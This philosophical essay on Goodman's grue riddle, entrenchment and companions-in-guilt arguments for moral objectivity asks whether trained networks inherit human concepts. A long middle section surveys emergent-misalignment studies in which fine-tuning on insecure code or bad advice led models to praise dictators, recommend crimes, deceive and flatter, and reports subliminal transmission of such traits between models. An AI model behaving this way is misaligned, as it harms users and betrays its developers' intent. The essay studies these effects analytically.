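Cowie thinks the standard case can't succeed. An error theorist can agree that the departure board is evidence that the train leaves at 8:25, meaning that it makes this more probable given what else we know. She can still deny that anyone has a categorical reason to believe it. To answer her, the defender of morality has to say that the evidence and the reason are the same thing. Cowie argues that the defender's argument fails whether or not this is true.

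If evidence and reasons for belief are different, the error theorist can accept that there is evidence without accepting that there are categorical reasons for belief. If they are the same, reasons for belief are just facts about probability, which error theorists need not find mysterious. Moral reasons have no equally plausible reduction to ordinary facts, so the two kinds of reason are no longer companions in guilt. Cowie thinks evidence and reasons for belief are different, because there can be evidence for a trivial truth that nobody has any interest in, and he sees no good ground for saying that such evidence counts in favour of believing it.

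Cosker-Rowland (2015), in *Rescuing Companions in Guilt Arguments*, replied to an earlier version of this objection. On her view, the strategy can work if moral reasons and reasons for belief are instances of fundamentally the same relation. It would then seem arbitrary to reduce that relation to ordinary facts when it links a fact to a belief but not when it links a fact to an action. Cowie answers the charge of arbitrariness by appealing to a common view of the mind, on which nobody acts without some desire but people form beliefs without one. This difference could explain why only one of the two kinds of reason reduces.

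Cowie's survey notes a problem with the reduction itself. If we say that a belief is reasonable when it is likely to be true, we have to say how likely, and the natural answer, "likely enough for the belief to be permissible", brings a norm back in.

Goodman's riddle already raises the question of what makes a predicate right within the standard case. Observing a thousand green emeralds raises the probability that the next one is green if we assign probabilities in the usual way. But someone who starts out expecting emeralds to be grue can assign probabilities so that the same observations raise the probability that the next one is blue. Anyone who treats evidential support as a plain fact therefore has to explain why our way of assigning probabilities is right, and the obvious answer is that "green" is the right predicate to project.

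### The argument from entrenchment

The argument about learned moral concepts combines parts from several authors, and none of them has put forward the whole. In full, it runs:

1. A predicate is projectible because it is better entrenched than its rivals.
2. The concepts a neural network learns are fit for new cases for the same kind of reason, with training in the place of past projections.
3. Physical and moral predicates depend on past use in the same way and to the same degree, and so do the matching learned concepts.
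4. Such dependence either (a) leaves objectivity intact or (b) removes it.
5. If (a), physical concepts remain objective despite depending on use, so dependence on use does not count against moral ones. If (b), physical concepts lose their objectivity along with moral ones.

The two halves of step 5 are the **rescue conclusion** and the **deflationary conclusion**.

Premise 1 is Goodman's stronger claim. Premise 2 needs separate evidence, since adjusting a network's values is not obviously projection in Goodman's sense. Premise 3, the **parity premise**, depends on whether people have in fact used words like "cruel" to generalize in the way they have used "green". Renford Bambrough came close to the parity premise in *Moral Scepticism and Moral Knowledge* (1979), without using Goodman's theory. In a passage that Lillehammer quotes, Bambrough holds that even in mathematics and physics people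 can offer each other arguments and evidence only if they share certain responses.

An older argument also used colour as the companion. John McDowell and others pointed out that colours depend on how we are built to see, yet a rose doesn't become blue because someone thinks it is. Perhaps values could depend on us in the same harmless way. Simon Blackburn and Crispin Wright objected that the comparison is strained. One obvious difficulty, as Cowie and Rowland note, is that moral properties are normative and colours are not. The argument from entrenchment largely avoids this difficulty because its companion for morality is the rightness of using "green" in induction, which is also normative if Dasgupta is correct that the notion of a right concept is normative.

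The closest published argument is in Dogramaci's *Explaining Our Moral Reliability* (2016), which uses induction itself as the companion. Allan Gibbard and Sharon Street had argued that if moral truths are independent of us, we can't explain why evolution would have led us to them, because any explanation has to assume that the attitudes that helped our ancestors survive, such as caring for their children, are correct. That assumes most of the morality in question. Dogramaci finds the same circularity in induction. Evolution can explain why our ancestors predicted well, since those who couldn't tell which berries were poisonous tended not to survive. But to conclude that their methods will also work for us, we have to assume that nature will continue as before, and only induction supports that. Dogramaci thinks it would be absurd to give up induction, and concludes that the objection to morality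 fails.

That argument is about whether our methods lead to true beliefs, whereas the argument from entrenchment is about which predicates those methods should use. Dogramaci's extra assumption doesn't settle that choice, because nature could continue as before with respect to "grue", in which case the next emerald would be blue.

### Why parity does not choose between the conclusions

Two people can agree on every detail of premises 1 to 3, including the history of moral language and everything that happens inside a network, and still reach opposite conclusions. They differ only over premise 4. Lillehammer points out that a similarity "can cut both ways", because the companion may turn out to share the problem. Cowie and Rowland illustrate this with mathematics. If scepticism about morality leads to scepticism about mathematics, most people will keep mathematics and reject the moral scepticism,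 but a determined sceptic can accept the link and give up both morality and mathematics.

Asking which conclusion is harder to accept is supposed to settle such disputes, but that test helps less here than it helps Dogramaci. Someone can accept the deflationary conclusion and still predict that emeralds will be green. As a claim about objectivity of category, it means only that nothing in the world makes "green" or "electron" the right category. Goodman accepted something close to this and kept induction. The conclusion would be far harder to accept if it also took away objectivity of truth, so that an electron's charge depended on someone's point of view. A defender of the rescue can't use the difficulty of giving up objective truth to rule out the milder view about categories. She needs a separate reason to think that a category can depend on use and still be objective.

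Even a successful rescue would answer only one complaint, that moral concepts depend on human use. Someone could accept the answer and still deny that morality is objective, for instance because she thinks moral judgments express feelings. Cowie and Rowland stress that companions-in-guilt arguments are negative, in that they show that an argument against morality fails without showing which premise is false or what the correct view is.

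Discussing Bambrough, Lillehammer observes that each good analogy removes one way of doubting ethics, and that the interesting ways of doubting it are finite in number, so the analogies can build a cumulative case. But his definition of companions-in-guilt arguments excludes those that defend ethics by explaining the troublesome feature away, and he suggests "companions in innocence" as a better name for some of them. A defence of moral objectivity that used "objective" to mean "correct by the standards of our practice" could also be accused of explaining the feature away. It might be a good theory of both physics and morality, but the critic was asking whether morality is objective in a stronger sense.

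### An illustrative calculation

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on one's view of physics. A person's credence in a claim is her degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. Let *p* be her credence that physical concepts are objective and *m* her credence that moral ones are, and suppose she treats the two questions as independent. She then learns that either both are objective or neither is. Before learning this she gave "both" a credence of *mp* and "neither" a credence of (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*). These are the only possibilities left, so her new credence that moral concepts are objective is

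*mp* / (*mp* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*)).

| | *m* before | *p* before | Both | Neither | *m* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident about physics | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.03 | about 0.93 |
| Doubtful about physics | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.48 | about 0.14 |

Both people start with the same doubts about morality and learn the same thing, but one becomes a confident believer in objective moral concepts and the other nearly gives up on them. In terms of odds, the formula multiplies the old odds on moral objectivity by the odds on physical objectivity. Odds of 19 to 1 on physics turn 2 to 3 on morality into 38 to 3, while odds of 1 to 4 turn it into 1 to 6. Learning "both or neither" therefore raises *m* if *p* is above one half, lowers it if *p* is below, and leaves it unchanged if *p* is one half. It also makes the two credences equal, so the first person's *p* falls from 0.95 to 0.93.

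The parity premise is also too weak to establish "both or neither". Even if physical concepts are objective, moral concepts might not be, for reasons unrelated to use. The confident person began with a credence of 0.57 in "physical concepts are objective and moral ones are not". Suppose she keeps half of this credence because of such reasons, while still ruling out the reverse case. Her credence in moral objectivity then rises from 0.4 to only about 0.55.

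### How the theory behind parity can lower *p*

The calculation holds *p* fixed while the person learns about parity. The central difficulty for the rescue is that someone who learns about parity from Goodman may not be able to keep *p* fixed.

She was presumably so confident about physics because she thought that "electron" picks out a real division in nature, one that would exist whatever anyone had said or predicted. According to Premise 1, however, "electron" is the right category because people adopted it and kept projecting it. If she accepts this, she loses much of her reason for setting *p* at 0.95. If *p* drops to 0.5 before she applies parity, the argument doesn't raise her confidence in the objectivity of morality. If it drops to 0.2, she ends up with the doubtful person's 0.14.

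She could protect *p* by saying that "electron" is right because it marks a natural property, and that its long record of use only reflects this. But she would then be rejecting premise 1, and with it the reason for treating "electron" and "cruel" alike. "Cruel" would need a natural property of its own, which the argument does not provide. Her position resembles the one Cowie describes in the standard case, where the best support for the companion also separates it from morality.

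This doesn't refute the rescue. Goodman's claim bears most directly on objectivity of category, and the charge of an electron might be independent of us even if the category "electron" is not. She might also have a reason for a high *p* that still holds if premise 1 is true. But she has to give that reason, because most people's confidence about physics comes from a picture of its categories that Goodman rejected.

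### Green and grue in a forum debate

Much of this argument came up in a June 2025 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) opened it with *Debate: Morality is Objective*, which invited readers to argue about whether morality is objective. Richard Y Chappell defended objective morality and compared justified goals with justified beliefs. Peter Wildeford replied that standards for belief depend on the goal of having accurate beliefs, and that they don't establish one true morality, just as the rules of chess don't establish one true game.

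Chappell then asked whether there is a fact about whether we should expect future emeralds to be green or grue. If there is, he argued, objective norms for induction are no less mysterious than objective norms for action. Wildeford answered that belief has accuracy as a built-in goal, whereas morality has no such goal.

Chappell replied that aiming at the truth doesn't settle the matter. Suppose that emeralds discovered after 2030 turn out to be blue. It was still reasonable in 2025 to expect green ones and unreasonable to expect grue ones, and he asked why. The example usefully separates the reasonable prediction from the true one, as Goodman did. A grue-speaker wants accurate beliefs as much as anyone, so the goal of accuracy can't explain why her prediction is unreasonable.

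Wildeford conceded that he had to "bite the bullet" and treat norms of belief as relative to a goal too, though one so widely shared that it feels unconditional. A few days later he added a different reply, that the companions-in-guilt argument fails because epistemic norms are "self-vindicating in a ...". Anyone who argues about what is true already uses standards for belief, but we can coherently describe worlds with radically different moral standards.

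Cowie made a similar point in an earlier version of his objection, published in 2014. If we accept reasons for belief because denying them is self-defeating, then they have a special feature that moral reasons lack, which weakens the comparison. Defenders of morality answer that this concedes too much, since an error theorist who accepts even one kind of categorical reason can no longer argue that no categorical reasons exist. Campbell, in *Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore's Paradox*, uses the incoherence of denying reasons for belief to defend the companions-in-guilt strategy.

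Wildeford's reply doesn't answer the question about emeralds, whichever side is right about reasons in general. People who project "grue" can be consistent, look for evidence and correct their mistakes, and we can describe such a community as coherently as one with strange morals. Arguing about the truth may commit everyone to some standard for belief, but not obviously to one that favours "green". Chappell's question doesn't show by itself that morality is objective, either. If a natural property privileges "green", a moral realist still has to find one for "cruel". If past use privileges "green" instead, Wildeford can accept the comparison and say that both standards are ours.

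## Whether entrenchment carries over to a trained network

Premise 2 of the argument from entrenchment holds that a network's learned concepts are fit to apply to new cases for the same kind of reason that "green" is, with training taking the place of past projections. A network does have to favour some continuations of its examples over others, as the geologist does, but it is much less clear that anything in its training amounts to a record of projections.

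### Why a learner must favour some predicates

Take four stones and two labels, green and blue. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label the stones. Suppose a learner has seen the first three, and all of them are green. Two of the sixteen labellings remain:

| | Stone 1 | Stone 2 | Stone 3 | Stone 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First labelling** | green | green | green | green |
| **Second labelling** | green | green | green | blue |

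If nobody examines stone 4 before *t*, the second labelling is "all four stones are grue".

Any rule for guessing the fourth label from the first three is right for eight of the sixteen possible labellings, which is no better than tossing a coin. The first three stones can be labelled in eight ways, and each way leaves two possible labellings of all four, one with a green fourth stone and one with a blue one. The rule makes one guess for each way, so it is right about one labelling and wrong about the other. Over all sixteen labellings, a rule that always predicts that the pattern will break therefore does exactly as well as one that predicts it will continue.

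The no-free-lunch theorem extends this result to learning in general. David Wolpert proved the first versions in the 1990s, and Lauc's *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?* (2018) sketches a simple proof. Suppose a learner beats chance by some margin on new cases of one concept. We can then construct a second concept that agrees with the first on all the training data and reverses it everywhere else, and on that concept the learner falls short of chance by the same margin. No method does better than guessing when its performance is averaged over all possible concepts. Machine learning researchers, including Wolpert, have usually traced the theorem to Hume. Lauc argues that it formalizes Goodman's riddle instead, because the data allow too many conclusions rather than none.

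Lauc also asks, without answering, whether entrenchment could limit the theorem. A record of past use that favours "green" would let the learner choose between the two labellings, but it would not by itself make the choice accurate. A learner who expects green is right nine times in ten if the all-green labelling holds in nine cases out of ten, but only once in ten if the all-grue labelling holds that often. Goodman never promised that valid inductions come true, so this is no objection to him. But engineers judge a network by its accuracy on new cases, and past use can explain that accuracy only together with some reason why the predicates in use suit the world.

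### Text, updates and architecture

Goodman thought entrenchment comes from the use of language, and he rejected explanations that appeal to how human beings are built. At least three things in a network might correspond to a record of projections: the human text it was trained on, the history of its training updates, and its architecture (how its parts are arranged and connected).

For a language model, the natural candidate for Goodman's record of past projections is the training text. It preserves part of that record, since people wrote much of it while generalizing about colours, metals, illnesses and each other. But training rewards the model for predicting the next word, whether or not the writer was projecting it. Text that includes Goodman's critics will contain "grue" many times but almost no projections of it. Frequency in the training text is therefore closer to familiarity than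 to entrenchment, and Goodman officially distinguished the two.

Because entrenchment belongs to classes, a network's concept can have it regardless of how the network learned the concept. A direction in the activations that picks out exactly the green things shares the entrenchment of "green", as a newly coined synonym would, but labelling a direction "green" does not entrench it if it picks out an unfamiliar class. This standard is demanding because the match has to hold even for cases nobody has tested. Some of the moral directions that Yu and colleagues extracted separated relevant posts from others only slightly better than chance. Accepting approximate matches would require some other way to exclude "grue", which matches "green" perfectly on every stone examined before *t*.

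An image model's main link to human language is the match between classes. The model may have trained on labels or captions, but not on a long written history of people generalizing. If one of its directions matches "speed", Goodman's theory implies that the direction is right to use because people have projected "speed" for centuries, regardless of the network's own history. A language model learned from text that people wrote, so the human record also helps to cause its concepts.

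Premise 2 could therefore mean merely that networks learn copies of concepts whose standing comes from human use. Networks would then add nothing to the original comparison between "green" and "cruel". The more interesting claim is that training itself gives a concept its standing.

The most obvious possible support for that claim is the training updates. Each update adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its error on a few examples, and features that helped tend to gain influence. This somewhat resembles a history of successful predictions, but an update does not involve adopting a generalization about unexamined cases. Any example from before *t* that strengthens a detector for green would also strengthen a detector for grue equally. The updates can favour green only if the network was already more likely to form a green detector, and they do not explain why it was.

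A network's architecture and the format of its inputs might play the role that entrenchment plays in Goodman's theory. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses grue and grants that what counts as simple depends on a language's basic terms. But he adds that if we define those terms "against the grain of the world", the world's behaviour will become more cumbersome to describe. A network's design fixes something like its basic terms. If it receives the colours of pixels and no information about dates, it has no way to treat green stones differently after *t*. An engineer could add the date as an input, and then the outcome would depend on other details of the design. For example, in the networks that learned to judge strings of brackets, details such as the number of layers influenced which of the two rules they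 followed.

This counts against premise 2, because a network's architecture corresponds to the way human beings are built, which Goodman refused to rely on. If the architecture determines the network's concepts, they are fit for new cases because of a bias that preceded any use. One could reply that architectures have a record too, since engineers keep the ones that have worked. But that is a record of success, which depends on what the world is like as well as on what people have done.

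The relevant class is easier to identify for a network than for a human speaker. As Dorst pointed out, a speaker's past usage alone cannot settle which class it is, but a researcher can copy a network, give the copy new kinds of input, and see how it classifies them. This test shows only a disposition, however, and Goodman's theory does not count dispositions.

### Predictive features with no human history

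In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Cameron Buckner considers features that no human practice has entrenched. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a network go wrong. In one case, a change too small for people to notice made a network classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. In another, a pair of patterned glasses made face recognition software identify a man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87 percent of the time. Images made to fool one network often fooled others, which even gave them the same wrong label. This was evidence against researchers' first assumption, that such errors came from quirks of a particular network and its training set.

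In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues ran two experiments that suggested an explanation. First, they trained networks only on adversarial images, and these networks classified ordinary new photographs well. Second, they removed from the training images the features that people cannot recognize, which made the resulting networks harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. Those features evidently carried useful information. Several research groups published comments on these findings, and even those that were initially sceptical replicated them.

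Buckner uses these experiments to reopen the question of why familiar predicates deserve our trust. W. V. Quine had answered Goodman by appealing to evolution, arguing that we notice that green things are alike because noticing it helped our ancestors. His answer gives us some reason to trust the predicates we find natural, but no reason to think that all others will fail. The 2019 networks relied on features outside human perception and practice, and those features carried over to new photographs. Buckner suggests that science might make progress by starting from predicates for such features.

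Goodman's rules can accommodate most of this, because they count against a new predicate only when it conflicts with a better entrenched one. On ordinary photographs, the strange feature and "panda" mostly agree. On the altered photograph they conflict, and the rules favor "panda," as a human viewer would. In some sciences there may be no entrenched rival. Buckner's speculative example is protein folding, where the AlphaFold network beat the best existing models on 40 of 43 test proteins in its first competition, perhaps by using patterns too complicated for people to grasp. The experiments are therefore not a counterexample to the rules, but they do undermine the idea that a network's features work on new cases because people have used them before.

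A feature can be useful for prediction without being a real property of the thing observed. Buckner compares the strange features to lens flares, which show where the light in a photograph came from but are partly a product of the lens. He calls such things artifacts and proposes detecting them by checking whether a feature turns up under many different methods and whether intervening on it changes anything else. Neither test depends on past use, so anyone who adopts them has a standard for good predicates other than entrenchment.

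Later experiments on language models found an effect equally hard for a human observer to anticipate, called subliminal learning. A model trained on another model's output picks up traits that the output does not seem to contain. For example, a model trained on number sequences from a model with a preference for owls came to prefer owls too. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained a model to give harmful answers and then had it solve mathematics problems. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the solutions, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 6.7 to 25.6 percent. Misaligned answers were coherent answers that a grading model judged unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful. No human reader would generalize from solved equations to bad medical advice. Both models started from the same original, though, so the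 link might be an artifact in Buckner's sense.

### From bad code to bad character

The best-studied moral case began with a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues (summarized in Nadaf 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a comparatively small set of 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. It gave such misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. The effect, which the team called emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

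In Goodman's terms, the 6,000 examples support two hypotheses and violate neither. The first is that the assistant does harm in every kind of task. The second is that it does harm when it writes code and behaves well otherwise. The second resembles "All emeralds are grue", because it joins two kinds of behaviour at a boundary that no example reveals. The model's answers followed the first hypothesis often enough that the pattern needs explaining.

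Goodman's account of inherited entrenchment suggests an explanation. In the marble example, an overhypothesis about bags made a single red marble informative about the rest of its bag. Human writing may support a similar overhypothesis that people who are malicious in one matter tend to be malicious in others. A piece of sabotaged code would then be highly informative about the rest of the assistant's conduct. This also fits the result with the security course, since a teacher who shows students faulty code gives no sign of malice.

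OpenAI researchers proposed a similar explanation without using Goodman's theory. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 incorrect answers in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned, and the matching sets of correct answers did not. To find out what had changed in the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features. One feature that had become more active also responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Pushing the original model along this feature's direction made it misaligned, and pushing misaligned models the opposite way suppressed the effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a range of characters,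 or "personas", from its first training on human text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened the malicious ones because they make bad advice more likely.

If this is right, we should be able to find the source of the personas in human writing. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four open models on harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 percent of the time, compared with less than half a percent after good advice. Next, they ranked a million web pages by how strongly each activated the features responsible for the misalignment. The top pages often described villains, domination and abuse, but fine-tuning on them mostly made the models incoherent, with few misaligned answers. Question-and-answer pairs that another model had written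 from the same pages worked better. In the largest model, they produced misaligned answers 10.4 percent of the time, compared with 4.0 percent for pairs written from random pages.

Both the content and the form of the pages therefore mattered, but it remains unclear whether the effect of form came from the question-and-answer format or the machine-written prose. Vetter and colleagues also had to substitute a public collection of web pages for the models' own training text, which is secret. And a page can activate a feature without having helped to form it.

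Fine-tuning on human writing can sometimes produce broad misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on answers from an online chemistry forum, using the highest-voted answer to each question in one set and the lowest-voted in the other. Both sets produced broad misalignment, although the low-voted answers produced more. Since even the high-voted answers had this effect, part of it may come from further training of any kind weakening a model's earlier safety training, rather than from the model learning bad character.

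Nadaf looked for the persona structure before any harmful fine-tuning. He had a model with 14 billion parameters read the same responses twice, once after telling it the speaker was reckless and once after telling it the speaker was careful. Its activations differed between the two readings along largely the same directions in four unrelated fields. When he removed these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing random directions left them at 27.5 percent.

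This is good evidence that the effect depends on something already in the model and shared across several topics. It is weaker evidence that this structure came from human text, because the developers had already trained the model to follow instructions, and that training could have produced it. The removal also stopped the model from giving the narrow bad advice that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach, so it may have destroyed the model's ability to represent any bad character at all. The security-course result, which most strongly suggests that models draw conclusions about character, did not appear in this model's answers. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time after training on the same code with an educational framing.

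### Is the broad lesson easier because of the record?

Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, who found that a model learns general misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to the training topic, judging by the efficiency and stability of each solution. To look for a narrow solution themselves, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice several times, varying how the size of the updates changed during training. None of the resulting models learned the advice as well as the others while behaving much better on other topics. Wang and colleagues obtained broad misalignment even from reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer. They infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

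The broad lesson could be easier because of a long record of use, a real division between good and bad conduct, or some accident of how networks store information. Telling these explanations apart would require varying the record while keeping everything else fixed, and Askin and colleagues came closest to doing this. They built an artificial language in which each prompt is a sequence of invented steps and each task has two acceptable answers, one arbitrarily called "aligned" and the other "misaligned". In one task, for example, the aligned answer is the last step and the misaligned answer is the first.

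1. They trained a small model from scratch, and varied the share of "misaligned" answers in this first training from 32.5 to 100 percent.
2. They trained it to give only "aligned" answers, on every task and every topic.
3. They fine-tuned it on "misaligned" answers to one task on one topic.
4. They measured how far the "misaligned" answers spread to the same task on other topics.

On the hardest task, a larger share of "misaligned" answers in the first training roughly doubled the later spread, from about 7 to 15 percent. On the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15 and 18 percent whatever the share. Neither kind of answer is worse than the other, so a real unity of wrongdoing cannot explain the result on the hardest task. Past exposure seems to affect how far new training generalizes, though exposure is not projection in Goodman's sense. But it made almost no difference on the task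 the model had learned best. If "green" and "cruel" are concepts that large models have mastered, this experiment gives little reason to think that they extend to new cases because of the length of their record.

Askin and colleagues also tested ordinary language, using three topics (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summaries). Misalignment spread more readily to the same task on a new topic than to a new task on the same topic. A model with a thoroughly bad character should behave badly in every task, so these models seem to have learned something narrower, closer to "gives harmful guidance".

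Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each of 822 test prompts lay to the training prompts in the model's activations. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more malicious answers. The average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance predicted the order perfectly. Models that were only told to act out an evil persona showed no such pattern. When they also rewrote advice as computer code, and code as advice, while keeping the content the same, the misalignment rate fell by 52.5 percent on average. This drop is hard to explain by entrenchment, since the harmful content belongs to the same class in either format. However, the distances result from earlier training, so human text could still have influenced them.

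The effect is also less regular than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Where it occurred, the models had learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task before they became misaligned. A narrow solution was therefore available for a while, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the general one is easier. The difference in results may be partly due to the training data, since Wang and colleagues found that insecure code had a weaker effect than bad advice.

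Surface features of the data can mislead researchers too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after a few good examples, but the apparent recovery depended largely on the lengths of the responses in the training data.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models on thirteen fine-tuning sets and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed widely in which kinds they showed. If they had all projected a single well-entrenched predicate such as "bad", we would expect more similar profiles. In November 2026, Domingues and colleagues wrote that the reason narrow training has such broad effects "remains open", because each explanation rests on different models and data. Models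 do carry moral groupings from one topic to another without being told to, but nobody has shown that they do so because of humans' past use of those groupings.

### Moral judgments in six languages

If language models inherit moral concepts from human text, their judgments should vary with the text. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, put moral dilemmas to 13 open models in six languages. For one set of dilemmas, speakers of each language had supplied their own judgments, so the comparison did not depend on translation. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with those speakers, the models scored as follows:

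| English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

The models' judgments therefore do not simply follow the community whose language they are using. They agreed with local speakers least in Hindi. On another set, judged by Chinese annotators, models did best in Russian and no better in Chinese than in English. The reasoning varied less than the verdicts. The model that Farid and colleagues examined most closely argued mainly from consequences in five of the languages and mainly from duties in Hindi.

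Farid and colleagues also traced the answers of one model whose training text is public. Only about 3 percent of the text in its English answers matched the training data word for word, and the share was similarly low in the other languages. One large web collection supplied more than 70 percent of the matches for Arabic, Hindi and Spanish, but only 18 percent for Russian. The model evidently does more than repeat moral verdicts it has read, as we would expect if it had learned a class of acts instead of a stock of phrases. But the tracing finds documents that share wording with an answer, and those documents may not have influenced the judgment.

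Goodman's rule about classes allows two readings of these results. If the words for "permissible" in the six languages apply to the same acts, they share one record, as "green" and *verte* do, and training mostly on English text does no harm. If they apply to different acts, each language has its own record, and a model that blends them may be projecting a class that none of the six communities has used.

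The design of such studies makes it hard to isolate the effect of the training text. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) points out that most of them do not separate the language of the question from the language in which the model reasons, so either could cause a change of verdict. The models may also just be less capable in Hindi than in English. Farid and colleagues asked only moral questions, and a matching set of physics questions would help test this possibility. If physics scores fell as steeply as moral scores from English to Hindi, the drop would probably reflect general competence, whereas a much smaller fall in physics would suggest that moral concepts depend more heavily on the training text.

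## Whether moral predicates are entrenched as physical ones are

According to the parity premise, physical and moral predicates depend on past use in the same way and to the same degree. Goodman's examples involve stones, birds and marbles, but he states his rules without reference to subject matter, so we can apply them to "wrong" and "cruel" as easily as to "green".

### A moral counterpart of grue

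Choose a date *t* and suppose, for simplicity, that every act is either wrong or permissible.

- An act is **grong** if someone judges it before *t* and it is wrong, or if nobody judges it before *t* and it is permissible.
- An act is **permong** if someone judges it before *t* and it is permissible, or if nobody judges it before *t* and it is wrong.

Suppose that before *t* people judged a thousand cases of someone beating a dog for fun, and every beating was wrong. Then every beating was also grong, so the cases support "All beatings of dogs for fun are grong" as well as "All beatings of dogs for fun are wrong". If someone beats another dog for fun the day after *t*, the first generalization implies that the act is permissible, and the second implies that it is wrong.

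As with "green" and "grue", the form of the definitions doesn't favor "wrong" over "grong", because one can also define "wrong" and "permissible" in terms of "grong" and "permong". Goodman's procedure does decide between the two hypotheses. Both pass his three tests and share their first predicate, but people have projected "wrong" many times and "grong" never, so the hypothesis about wrongness overrides its rival, just as "All emeralds are green" overrides "All emeralds are grue".

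The moral case needs the record of past use as much as the physical case does, even though the date of a judgment seems obviously irrelevant to whether an act is wrong. Philosophers widely accept that a wrong act must be wrong because of some other feature it has, a principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* calls the "because constraint". Here the feature is presumably the dog's pain. But someone who projects "grong" can accept the constraint and add that pain makes an act wrong only if somebody judges the act before *t*. If we reply that the date is irrelevant, she can ask what makes it irrelevant. The same question arises about emeralds, whose colour depends on what they are made of and not on when anyone examined them. In both cases, either past use settles which features are relevant or something else does.

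At this level the parity premise is true, but many other predicates are entrenched in the same way. "Tasty" and "off-side" are also better entrenched than their dated counterparts. Nobody concludes that the taste of asparagus is independent of the eater, or that the off-side rule is part of nature.

The premise also claims that moral and physical predicates depend on use to the same degree, but it is hard to measure how often people have projected moral predicates. People do make inductions with moral words. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who has found every member of a society they have met honest concludes that Walter, another member, is honest too. The particularist Jonathan Dancy once read "pain is bad" as a reminder that pain has often been bad and may well be so again, which is close to a projection in Goodman's sense. But people often use moral words to judge past acts, or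 to repeat rules they learned from their parents rather than inferred from cases. The philosopher John McDowell describes the virtuous person as someone who sees what each situation calls for without applying universal principles. If most moral judgment is like that, people apply "wrong" far more often than they project it, and Goodman's official theory counts only projections. "Wrong" would still be better entrenched than "grong", which has no record of use, but it is doubtful that it would be as well entrenched as "green".

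### Examined cases and counterexamples

Goodman's earlier tests, whether anyone has found a supporting case and whether anyone has found a counterexample, are harder to apply to morality. A geologist examines an emerald by looking at it, and a blue one would violate "All emeralds are green" whatever she had expected. To examine a case of "All broken promises are wrong", somebody has to judge whether a particular broken promise was wrong.

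Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith describe such a judgment in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). We learn that someone broke a promise, and judge the act wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and judge the act right. Finally, we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our first verdict. The act is a counterexample to the generalization that breaking promises is wrong at the second stage, but not at the third. These descriptive facts changed our verdict only because we already thought that saving lives matters more than keeping promises. Someone who thinks that promises bind absolutely could learn the same facts and never find a counterexample.

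W. V. Quine made this a general charge against ethics. Sinclair (2011), in *Morton White's Moral Pragmatism*, quotes him regretting the "methodological infirmity of ethics as compared with science". Quine argued that scientists can check a prediction against the course of nature, but we can judge an act "only by our moral standards themselves". Folke Tersman explains in *Quine on Ethics* (1998) that this led Quine to contrast moral judgments with those that can be true or false.

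Quine based the charge on what he called observation sentences, such as "It's raining" or "That's a rabbit". All speakers of the language will agree to such a sentence when they receive the relevant sensory stimulation, and this agreement provides the checkpoints that make science objective. In Quine's view, "That's outrageous" would not qualify as an observation sentence even if every witness to certain evil acts condemned them on sight, because people also apply it to many other acts, and whether they do so depends on background information that other witnesses may lack.

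The charge concerns the step in Goodman's procedure that tests hypotheses for violation. Goodman uses entrenchment only to choose among hypotheses with no known counterexample, so in physics, observation eliminates many candidates before the past use of their predicates matters. If a community's moral standards determine what it accepts as a counterexample, then in ethics past use both ranks the surviving hypotheses and influences which ones survive.

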